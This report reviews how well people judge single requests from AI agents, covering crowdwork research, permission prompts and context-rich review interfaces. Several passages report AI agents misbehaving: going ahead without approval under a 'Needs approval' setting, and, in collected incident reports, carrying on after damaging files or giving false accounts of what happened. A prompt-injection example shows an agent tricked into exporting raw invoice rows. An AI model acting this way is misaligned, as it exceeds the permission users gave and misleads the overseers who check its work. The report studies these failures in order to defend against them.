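# The quality of human judgment when AI agents call on people for single decisions

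## How AI agents call on people, and how the answers are judged

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools for tasks such as searching the web, editing files, running programs, sending email and spending money. Agents do much of this alone but sometimes stop to call on a person. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code may need permission to run a command. An agent booking a trip may need its user to say whether a night flight is acceptable. In this report, a request is any single call from an agent, or from some other automated workflow, to a person for an answer. It is often one line long, and the person who answers it may have seen none of the earlier work.

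The agent then acts on the answer, so the answer's quality matters. There are two bodies of evidence on that quality. The older one is about two decades of research on crowdwork, small paid tasks that many people do online, usually without knowing the wider purpose. The newer one consists mostly of studies from 2025 and 2026 of people supervising agents.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a small firm has told an agent to clean up its customer database. After forty minutes, the agent has found 412 records that look like duplicates, and its next step is to delete them. The firm's settings require a person to approve any deletion.

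To call on a person, the agent's language model produces a structured tool call, just as it would to run a web search. The software around the model then pauses the run until the person's answer comes back.

The model also has to write a message. The message could be just "Delete 412 duplicate records?", or it could be a paragraph that explains how the agent decided that two records match and adds that 31 of the pairs have different phone numbers and that there is no backup. These further facts are context, which is the information outside the item itself that is needed to judge it, including the earlier steps, the goal and the limits the user has set. Unless the person looks for more, they have only the context the model included.

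The office manager sees the message on a phone, probably while doing something else, with two buttons below it. The manager presses one, and the software receives a "yes", or in other cases a number or a line of text. It adds that value to the record of the run, and the model continues from there. The recorded "yes" is the same whether the person spent ten minutes checking or just wanted to clear the notification.

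This exchange can go wrong at many points. The message may not mention that the backup is missing. Its wording may steer the manager towards one answer, and the buttons may not include the right one ("delete only the exact matches"). The manager may have only a minute to decide, or may have already answered thirty such messages that morning. The agent may later treat consent to one deletion as consent to deletions in general.

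### What agents ask for, and whom they ask

The deletion request is a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Other requests are for information, such as the budget or the right contact's name, or for a preference, such as an aisle or window seat. The rest are for a judgment of quality, such as which of two drafts is better or whether a translation is accurate. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides what people can offer an agent into authority, information and capabilities. Real messages mix these types of request. An agent that asks "Shall I book the cheaper hotel?" is requesting both a preference and permission to spend money, so someone who says yes while thinking only about the hotel also authorizes the payment.

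Agents ask people for permission, facts, preferences and verdicts on quality, and a bad answer means something different in each case. A person who wrongly grants permission lets through an action that is harmful or that the user never wanted. If a person gives a wrong fact, someone can usually check it later. Preferences have no correct answer to check against, so the closest test is whether the person would have answered the same way if the question had been worded differently, or still agrees with the answer after seeing the result. Verdicts on quality depend on skill, but a person without that skill can give one just as quickly.

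The choice of respondent matters as much as the question. The agent's own user knows the goal and will live with the outcome, but often cannot judge the step, as when a shopkeeper must approve a database command. A specialist (a lawyer, a security engineer) can judge the step, but does not know what has happened earlier in the run and costs a lot per minute. A hired stranger usually has only the message to go on and no stake beyond the fee. Strangers can be a good choice for checking whether a shop is open, but they are a poor choice for answering a permission prompt because they have no authority over the user's accounts.

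### From human computation to tool calls

Programmers used people's answers as steps in their programs well before today's AI agents existed. They did this mainly on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where, according to Amazon, businesses break large manual projects into microtasks small enough for scattered workers to complete over the internet. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reports that it once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks. Most customers used it in bulk, for example by posting a thousand images and collecting a thousand labels.

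*TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) presents a toolkit for writing programs in which one person's answer determines what the next person sees. The toolkit makes a human answer look like an ordinary function call. In the opening example, a script of about a dozen lines asks five workers in turn "What's fun to see in New York City?" and shows each one the ideas so far. It then sorts the ideas by showing workers pairs of them, asking "Which is better?", and turning each vote into a 1 or a −1. Tasks on the marketplace could be as short as ten seconds and pay as little as one cent.

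People are slow and cost money, and a program that calls on them may crash before it finishes. Little and colleagues solved this by letting the program crash on purpose. When the script reaches a question that nobody has answered yet, it stops, and the system reruns it from the top a little later. Any step that the programmer has marked with the word "once" runs a single time, and the system stores its result in a database. Each rerun can therefore reuse the stored answers without paying for them again and continue to the first question still open. An agent that waits for its user similarly pauses, stores the answer, and resumes.

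People working in such a loop sometimes did impressive work. A year earlier, in a short demonstration paper under the same name, Little and colleagues had offered workers five cents each to help decipher a passage of deliberately terrible handwriting, with votes to decide whether each change was an improvement. The first version still had nine question marks for words nobody could read, most of them near the start. The sixth was a nearly complete paragraph with four wrong words and a few that workers still marked as doubtful.

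In VizWiz, also from 2010, the questions came directly from people with a stake in the answers. A blind person took a photograph with a phone, spoke a new question about it each time, and heard answers from several Mechanical Turk workers, who had the photograph and the recording. Its makers saw people as a backup for software that was, in the words of the laboratory ROC HCI, "fragile (but fast and cheap)". The laboratory's page mentions answers in less than 30 seconds. Users in the field deployment waited just over two minutes on average for their first answer, even though the system recruited workers before users had asked anything.

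Quinn and Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, classified the existing systems and looked for gaps between them. Under the definition they adopted, the problem must be one that computers might someday solve, and a computational system or process must direct the human participation. The second condition fits AI agents very well, but the first fits less well than it used to. A computer may one day read any handwriting, but a permission prompt exists because someone wants a person to decide, and better software does not remove that reason. It is also up to users to state their preferences, however well a model might guess them.

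*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes calling on people as already an ordinary business practice. When an AI system "trips up or can't finish the job", companies call on people to quietly complete it, and those people handle pieces of projects rather than products.

Agents differ from these earlier programs partly in how they connect to people. They reach outside services through tool interfaces, and a widely used standard for these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets an agent find out what a service offers and call it. A service staffed by people can be in the same list as a calendar or a search engine. The larger difference is who writes the question. A TurKit programmer decided in advance where in the program a person would answer and how the question would be worded, whereas an agent's model decides both during the run, each time it asks.

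### RentAHuman, a market for hired strangers

The best-known attempt to build a market on this basis is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that agents could hire people, mainly for physical tasks. An agent can connect to it through MCP or an ordinary programming interface. The company's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, describes the process. The customer describes the task and the proof required, chooses a person or lets an agent choose, reviews the proof, and releases the payment from escrow. The site mostly advertises errands, such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package, but it also offers to find out which of several designs people prefer, which is a request for a verdict in the sense above.

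The same page reports more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure counts sign-ups, and several sources suggest that the work is on a much smaller scale. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every listing that was publicly visible on February 20, 2026, and found 303. Of these, 37 had the status "completed", but 35 of the 37 showed no worker in any of their places, which is possible because a requester can close a listing by hand. Some listings sought hundreds of people, so there were 12,049 places in total, of which workers appear to have filled 295. (One sentence in the paper compares the 295 with the 303 listings instead, which does not fit the paper's own breakdown.) The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, so there was no lack of willing people.

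A later and more careful count, in YeckehZaare (2026), *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, had a similar result. Coders reviewed 981 listings from May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and kept 779 that advertised an actual task. Customers had already cancelled 404 of these. The study covers only advertisements, so it doesn't show how much work anyone did or how well. In October, Parolari (2026) reported in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* that some users had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, a WIRED reporter who offered himself for hire at five dollars an hour earned nothing in two days, though one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated over a job delivering flowers.

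It is also unclear how many of the customers are agents. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 listings were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". Users or the platform assign these labels, and no public information confirms them. Mehta and Deshkumar used the site's account numbers to tell how each listing arrived. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had come in through MCP or the programming interface, and all 99 were labelled "human". Arrival through a programming interface doesn't prove that an agent acted alone either, since a person can write a script. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. RentAHuman is good evidence that an agent can hire a stranger, but it is much weaker evidence that agents often do, and it provides no evidence on whether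 the strangers' answers are any good.

Workers in this market may know very little about the jobs they accept. Pérez Colomé describes a job in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it. The JURIST commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes a hypothetical agent that is told to learn a person's daily routine. It could hire one stranger to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car stands outside at night. Each worker would see only one harmless-looking errand and could reasonably accept it. This limits what any respondent can contribute, because even a careful one cannot detect a danger that the message doesn't reveal.

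### How far crowdwork resembles an agent's request

Much of the experimental evidence on small judgments comes from Mechanical Turk or similar platforms. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as the date for closing Mechanical Turk permanently, but the findings are still useful to the extent that answering an AI agent resembles crowdwork. In some respects it does. A crowdworker and a person answering an agent both get a narrow question, often without knowing what the answer is for. Both also deal with software, so nobody sees when they look puzzled, and they may have no way to ask a question back.

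Users differ from crowdworkers in two large ways, the first of which is how much they stand to lose. A crowdworker who mislabels a photograph loses a few cents at worst, whereas a user who approves the wrong deletion loses the records. That may make users more careful. But users also want the job finished, which crowdworkers have no particular reason to want, and every refusal delays it. This could make users more willing to approve, so it isn't safe to assume that they do better than crowdworkers just because they have more to lose.

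The other difference is that a crowdwork requester normally writes one question and applies it to thousands of items, while an agent writes a new question each time and usually puts it to one person. The requester has time to test the wording, and can include items with known answers or give the same item to five people and compare their answers. An agent's badly worded question may never be asked again, so nobody finds out that it was bad. Asking each question only once also makes the answers hard to grade. To learn how often users approve harmful actions, an experimenter generally has to plant some and count how many the users approve.

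Findings about the effects of narrow questions, missing facts or leading phrases should carry over fairly well to people answering AI agents. Findings about people who rush because they are paid per task should carry over to strangers an agent hires, but much less to the agent's own user. RentAHuman's workers fall in between. They have the same stake as crowdworkers, but when the customer really is an agent, they answer a kind of question that nobody has tested.

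### Measuring the answers

Answers to permission prompts and right-or-wrong verdicts are judged mainly by three measures. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that the person rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of harmless or correct items that they reject. Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates to measure how well the person tells the two kinds of item apart, regardless of any general tendency to say yes or no.

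A fourth number, the approval rate, is the share of all requests that people approve. A company that runs an agent can read it straight from its logs, but it is nearly useless as a measure of quality. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer catches 6 of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50. This reviewer approves 4 harmful requests and about 940 harmless ones, an approval rate of 94%. Someone who approves 94% of requests at random, without reading them, has the same approval rate but lets through about 9 of the 10 harmful requests on average.

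The share of right answers is also a poor guide. Because 990 of the 1,000 requests were harmless, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, while the careful reviewer is right about 95% of the time.

Sensitivity does separate them. The formula is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the careful reviewer z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. A reviewer with that sensitivity who saw one harmful and one harmless request side by side would pick out the harmful one about 91% of the time. For the random approver both rates are 6%, and d′ is zero. (The formula assumes that harmful and harmless requests produce impressions of danger that follow two bell curves of equal width, which is a convenience and only roughly true.)

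Sensitivity leaves open where the person draws the line. Two more reviewers might see exactly as well as the careful one, and yet one of them rejects only when nearly certain while the other rejects at the first doubt:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught, of 10 | Harmless requests rejected, of 990 | Approval rate | Right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | about 50 | 94% | 95% | 1.9 |
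| Random | 0 or 1 | about 59 | 94% | 93% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99% | none |
| Equally perceptive, lenient | about 3 | about 10 | 99% | 98% | 1.9 |
| Equally perceptive, strict | 8 or 9 | about 198 | 79% | 80% | 1.9 |

The best choice among the three perceptive reviewers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do to the agent's owner. Accepting 198 needless refusals may be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a database, but not to prevent an ugly chart. A design change that makes people stricter will raise the catch rate without making them more perceptive, so readers can't determine which of the two changed from a study that reports only the catch rate.

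Small samples also make catch rates hard to estimate. If a person catches six of ten harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Ordinary work may produce only ten harmful requests in a thousand, so measuring one user's rate precisely could take months. Experimenters get around this by making harmful requests far more common than they are in real use, but people who know that harm is frequent may look harder for it.

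## Requests that arrive without their context

A reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones only if the two look different on the screen. An office manager who is asked "Delete 412 duplicate records?" sees the same message whether or not the firm has a backup. However carefully the manager reads it, they can't tell those two cases apart, so their sensitivity (d′) for that pair is zero.

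How much missing context matters depends on how many items need outside facts and whether those facts would make an item look worse or better. The best older evidence comes from research on online abuse and machine translation, where people judged the same material with and without context.

### Online comments with and without the conversation

On a Wikipedia discussion page, someone replied "Great argument!" to a comment that included the words "you're inherently stupid". The reply reads as sarcasm there, but looks like praise on its own. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from such pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers, with three workers per comment in each group. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments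 (5.2%). Of those, the group with context judged nine toxic and four not toxic.

The group with context judged 16 comments toxic, and the group without it flagged only 7 of those. If we take the verdicts with context as correct, the workers without context had a false rejection rate below 2% and a catch rate of about 44%. They were still right about 95% of the comments, because nearly all the comments were harmless with or without context. With only 16 toxic comments, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%, and two groups of three people would disagree on a few borderline comments even if both saw the same thing. In a larger comparison, workers also judged more comments toxic with context (1.5% of 10,000) than without it (0.6% of another 10,000), though the two groups saw different comments.

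On Twitter the effect was much larger and ran in the opposite direction. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 8,018 tweets were abusive, with the earlier tweets from the thread shown. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. Three workers judged each tweet each time. The number of tweets counted as abusive was 1,472 (18%) without context and 800 (10%) with it, so at least 672 tweets counted as abusive only when judged alone. In one of them the writer swears and says they are hanging up, but the previous tweet shows that this is a joke about a phone call another user was planning.

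Swearing explains much of the change. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the "abusive" label matched the presence of a swear word, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The figure was 0.77 for tweets judged alone and 0.39 for tweets judged in context. Workers who couldn't see the conversation relied on the wording of the tweet itself, and friends on Twitter often swear at each other. Rude comments among Wikipedia editors are probably more often polite on the surface, which would explain why context there increased the number of comments judged abusive.

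An agent's requests are usually more like the Wikipedia comments. They are polite sentences or familiar commands, so a missing fact is more likely to make a dangerous request look safe than to make a safe one look dangerous. The Twitter pattern, where something harmless looks bad without its context, will also occur. A command that wipes a whole folder looks alarming to a user who doesn't know that the agent created the folder a minute earlier, and the user may refuse it needlessly.

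Context can also change very little. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, showed 10,000 posts together with the previous post to five workers each, and compared the results with the judgments of ten workers per post who had seen no context. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. The share of workers who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6%, but with ten workers on one side and five on the other, some of these shifts are bound to be noise. (The paper describes the fall as consistent with the 2020 experiment, which in fact found more toxic comments with context.)

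Most of those posts were plainly harmless, so there was little for context to change. The workers also saw only one earlier post. But when Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave workers all the earlier comments in a discussion, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The team went back to showing a single earlier comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than its reply, which made people read it. An experiment in which context changes few labels may therefore have used items that didn't need it, shown too little of it, or shown it to people who skipped it.

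People who lack context may also be more likely to say yes. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, used 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and asked crowdworkers whether a recommendation fitted what the film-seeker wanted. Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation called more recommendations relevant than workers who saw some or all of it, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. Someone who gets a permission prompt with no background has similarly few grounds for objecting.

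The same study found a simple way to supply much of the missing context. Agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.53 with no context and 0.70 with the full conversation. Adding only the user's first request, found by searching for phrases such as "looking for", gave 0.75. A summary by the language model GPT-4 gave 0.60, and GPT-4's restatement of what the user wanted gave 0.51. Workers can agree and still be wrong, and the study had no ratings from the film-seekers themselves. The film-seekers also rarely changed their minds during a conversation, whereas people working with an agent often add new limits along the way. Even so, the user's own words are short and easy to include, and in this study they led to more agreement than GPT-4's versions did.

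When people compare two chatbots' answers to a vague question, adding facts about the user can change which model wins, according to *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024).

### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Most of the comments contained enough evidence to be judged alone. But a translated article can have faults in how its sentences fit together, even when each sentence is acceptable. In 2018 a research team reported that its Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators on news articles, after bilingual crowdworkers rated the output one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that rating isolated sentences had hidden the difference between the system and the professionals.

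In one study, professional translators chose between a human and a machine translation, judging both single sentences and whole articles. Four of them saw the Chinese original and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. On single sentences they preferred the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, with 19 ties, which is not a reliable difference. On whole articles they preferred the human translation 104 times and the machine one 74 times, with 22 ties, so the machine's share fell from 50% to 37%. Four other translators saw only the English and judged how well it read. They preferred the machine translation 32% of the time on single sentences and 22% on whole articles.

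One six-sentence article was about an app whose name the human translator consistently translated as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences cannot tell that the name changes in the next.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the raters caught nearly all the nonsense translations that the researchers had hidden among the items. They marked down all but 5 of the 128 among the sentences and all but 1 of the 40 among the articles. Expertise didn't make up for the missing text either, since the raters were professionals and still saw no reliable difference in meaning between the single sentences. The study was small, and its raters often disagreed (kappa between 0.13 and 0.32). The machine also translated each sentence without looking at the others, as systems of that time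 generally did, so the result is no guide to the quality of translation software today, though the point about the reviewers still holds.

Each step an agent takes uses what earlier steps produced, so its steps are more like the sentences of an article than a pile of comments. Many requests will still include enough evidence to judge them, such as a payment to an account the user has never heard of. For the rest, someone has to show the reviewer the earlier steps, as when a large job is split into microtasks.

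### Steps that are harmless alone and harmful together

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". During the job, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a person who checks every part of the request finds nothing wrong, even though approving it would send the auditor the raw rows that the user ruled out.

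*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish local from cumulative violations. A person can see a local violation in the proposed action itself, such as sending a file to someone the user has prohibited, but can see a cumulative violation only by connecting the action with earlier steps. Printing the recipient's name in large letters would help a person catch a local violation, but it would not help in the invoice case.

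The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to find out what reviewers need to see. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps. Two thirds of the harmful requests were cumulative violations.

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people on each. The first, a plain prompt, showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments (the values the agent would pass to the tool). The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, showed the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of saying yes.

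The ledger follows four design principles:

- It restates the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word at the top of the screen.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient as a separate program recorded them, not as the agent describes them. If any of these change after the review, the system checks again.
- Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps. In the invoice case this begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the email would transfer that file to the auditor.
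- It links every such statement to the recorded events behind it, and marks missing evidence as missing.

The ledger never calls an action a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the stated effect with the restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved, of 120 | Catch rate | Harmless requests rejected, of 120 | d′ | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
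| Plain prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 45.0% | 10 (8.3%) | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 52 (43.3%) | 56.7% | 12 (10.0%) | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Original instruction and chronological log added | 39 (32.5%) | 67.5% | 15 (12.5%) | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts organised by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 75.8% | 17 (14.2%) | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell at every step, from 55.0% to 24.2%. Reviewers with more information also refused more harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from greater strictness. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well reviewers tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, separately from how strict they are. For the ledger, d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.70 + 1.07 = 1.77, against 1.26 for the plain prompt. If reviewers with the plain prompt had kept their sensitivity of 1.26 but become strict enough to refuse 14.2% of harmless requests,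 their catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%. With the ledger it was 76%, so on this estimate strictness accounts for about 12 points of the improvement and better discrimination for about 19.

The estimate of the rise in d′ is rough. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 1.1 even if we treat all the decisions as independent, which they weren't because each person made twelve. The fall in unsafe approvals between the plain prompt and the ledger is much more certain.

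The evidence is weakest for the last step, from log to ledger. After adjusting for the type and length of the task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have made no difference. They also didn't publish a plan for this analysis before collecting data, and they describe it as exploratory. The study is good evidence for giving reviewers the missing facts, but it only suggests that arranging them in a ledger helps.

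The median decision took twice as long with the ledger as with the plain prompt, and volunteers rated their workload more than half again as high on a standard questionnaire. Someone who answers thirty prompts in a morning would spend roughly 17 minutes on them instead of 8. But with the ledger, volunteers answered 82% of the comprehension questions correctly, up from 57%, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

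Even with all the facts on the screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger gave no advantage over the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

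The plain prompt may also have worked better here than it would in ordinary use. The volunteers caught 54 of the 120 harmful requests. They would have caught about 47 if they had rejected all 40 local violations and rejected the 80 cumulative ones only as often as harmless requests. The difference could be chance, but the short descriptions may have contained hints that a real attacker would avoid. Also, half of the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary use.

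Someone or something also has to work out the consequence, and in this design a monitor does so by recording what each file came from. When the agent writes a new file z′ using inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies the rule L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ), where L is the set of sources behind a file. The new file therefore inherits every source of every input. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it counts a sensitive file as a source even if the agent read it without copying anything from it. In the invoice case, report.csv inherits "raw invoice rows", and the monitor can compare that with "summary totals only". It then classes the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record has gaps, unknown.

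In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it detected only 16 of the 80, so software needs context too. The volunteers, however, saw only correct consequence statements. Nobody knows yet how many would have noticed a wrong one, and a confidently worded summary with a mistake in it might do more harm than a bare prompt.

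### What deployed prompts display

Most prompts in products give people little more information than the two simplest interfaces in that experiment did. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent systems as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of them ask people for approval during a run, and the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line.

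The default prompts of Manus and ChatGPT's Actions feature amounted to "Allow this action?" with no background. Other systems give more. Claude Code shows a raw command by default but displays the exact changes before editing a file, and Gemini CLI explains the risk when it requests wider permissions. GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that the user can expand. Wang and colleagues sort these displays into six types, none of which consists of showing the user's own restrictions next to the action. They worked mainly from public documentation, so they can't tell how often users see each type, and products change quickly.

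Users may also not know which earlier steps a person approved. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes went ahead without asking, for example when it created an email draft. Its explanation was that it had inferred permission from the researchers' instructions. A user who is then asked to approve the next step could reasonably believe that they have approved every earlier step.

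People say they want roughly the information that Hossain and colleagues added. In interviews and a survey, the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, none of which a raw command shows directly.

A request may not reveal what the action will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could allow it. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

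In one of these prompts, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". That is a routine command for installing software, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show the code. In another example, the user had asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense script of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user picked the option that also let Codex run the editing command in future without asking.

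We can't estimate from these reports how often prompts mislead people, because users write about disasters and nobody counts the prompts that worked. The reports do limit what we can conclude from the experiment with the volunteers. Adding the exact arguments cut unsafe approvals by almost 12 percentage points in that experiment, but most people can understand a recipient and a file name. The exact text of a command is much less useful to someone who can't predict its effects.

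Having the agent write a longer message won't reliably solve this, because the agent may not know the effects either. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that include the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in another 11%. Their remedy, like the monitor behind the ledger, relies on a separate record. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and lists the files it has actually modified, deleted or renamed, so the user can check the list before making the changes permanent.

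## Large tasks split into small judgments

An agent that stops for approval at every step splits its job into pieces and hands them out one at a time. Crowdwork researchers call this decomposition. In its full form, someone divides a large job into microtasks, different people each judge one piece without seeing the rest, and a program or another person combines the results. For example, a publisher could have twenty people each check one chapter of a translated manual, then print the manual if all twenty approve.

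Splitting a large task into small judgments is fast, and nobody has to read the whole manual. But small mistakes accumulate, and some faults can't be seen in any one piece, like the app name that changed from sentence to sentence in the translated article.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has twenty steps and people judge each one correctly 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty judgments are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, people would have to judge each step correctly about 99.7% of the time.

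The usual remedies are to have a second person review each answer, or to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer:

| Arrangement | Each step right | All twenty right |
|---|---|---|
| One person per step | 95% | 36% |
| One person, plus a reviewer who corrects 60% of the mistakes | 98% | 67% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 99.3% | 86% |
| Majority of three, some mistakes shared | 97.7% | 63% |

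The last row is the most realistic for requests with missing context. It assumes that the message leaves out a decisive fact on 2% of steps, so everyone gets those steps wrong. Each person also makes independent mistakes on 3% of the other steps. Each person is still right about 95% of the time, but three people voting now finish the whole job without a mistake only 63% of the time. Adding voters could never raise that above 67%, because they can correct each other's independent mistakes but can't supply a fact that none of them has.

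The damage from one mistake depends on how the judgments are combined. One bad rating hardly changes an average of many, but in a chain, where each person works from the previous person's answer, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) had 325 crowdworkers solve a fictional terrorist plot through such a chain of small tasks. The workers' performance depended on the amount and quality of the material they received.

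If a job goes ahead only when everyone approves, needless refusals accumulate too. With a false rejection rate of 5% per step, 64% of harmless twenty-step jobs would be stopped. The same rule helps when a danger is visible at more than one step, because one refusal is enough to stop the job. If two people would each catch the danger 60% of the time, at least one of them will catch it 84% of the time. The rule doesn't help with a harm like the invoice export, where every reviewer could correctly find nothing wrong with their own piece.

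### When each piece contains what the worker needs

Splitting a task can make people more accurate if nothing is lost in the split. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave 110 people one of three kinds of task, each in a whole and a split version. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, either as a single task or by seeing one price at a time and adding it to a running total. Others put seven lines of numbers in order, either by dragging them into place or by comparing two at a time. The rest typed out 30 seconds of an audiobook, either in one go or in five parts divided at natural pauses.

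People made fewer errors with the split versions. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a wrong total on the receipt fell from about 10% to 5%, and the improvement was clear across the three tasks combined. About 77% of participants found the split version easier. It was slower, though the paper gives conflicting figures for the extra time on arithmetic, about 42 seconds in the text and 19 in the model. Transcribing the audio took about as long either way, probably because people given the whole clip were already stopping and starting it themselves. There was weak evidence that interruptions slowed people down less when the task was split.

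But the same person did all the pieces in this experiment. Each step also needed only the running total and the next price, so a stranger could have added that price correctly without seeing the receipt, though they could not have noticed if the total was already wrong. The result supports working in small steps, but it is much weaker evidence for giving the steps to different people, and weaker still when the steps depend on facts from earlier in the job.

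Order and timing can also cancel some of the benefit. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2014 report by Lasecki and others, which found that work took far longer with breaks between microtasks than in a continuous sequence. The same group returned to the subject in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (2015). *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016) found that in writing tasks, people completed simple microtasks faster when the previous one was of the same type. An agent's requests usually lack both advantages, because they arrive whenever a decision comes up in the run, perhaps an hour apart, and a question about hotels may come just before one about deleting files.

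A fixed sequence of microtasks also requires someone to know the pieces in advance. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that such workflows constrain complex work, where goals change and people need to change the plan. An AI agent can revise its plan during a run, which removes part of this problem. But if the only buttons are "allow" and "refuse", the person answering may still have no way to say that the plan itself is wrong.

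### Telling people what the work is for

Telling workers what their piece of a task is for might improve their answers by making them care more or by giving them information that changes the right answer. A large experiment on Mechanical Turk tested the first possibility.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. One group learned that they were helping researchers identify tumor cells, and the researchers thanked them for it. A second was asked to mark "objects of interest" and wasn't told why. A third wasn't told why either, and learned that its work would be discarded. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned ten cents for the first image and less for each one after that, down to two cents. They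 could stop after any image.

| What workers learned | Marked at least one image | Marked five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping to find tumor cells | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
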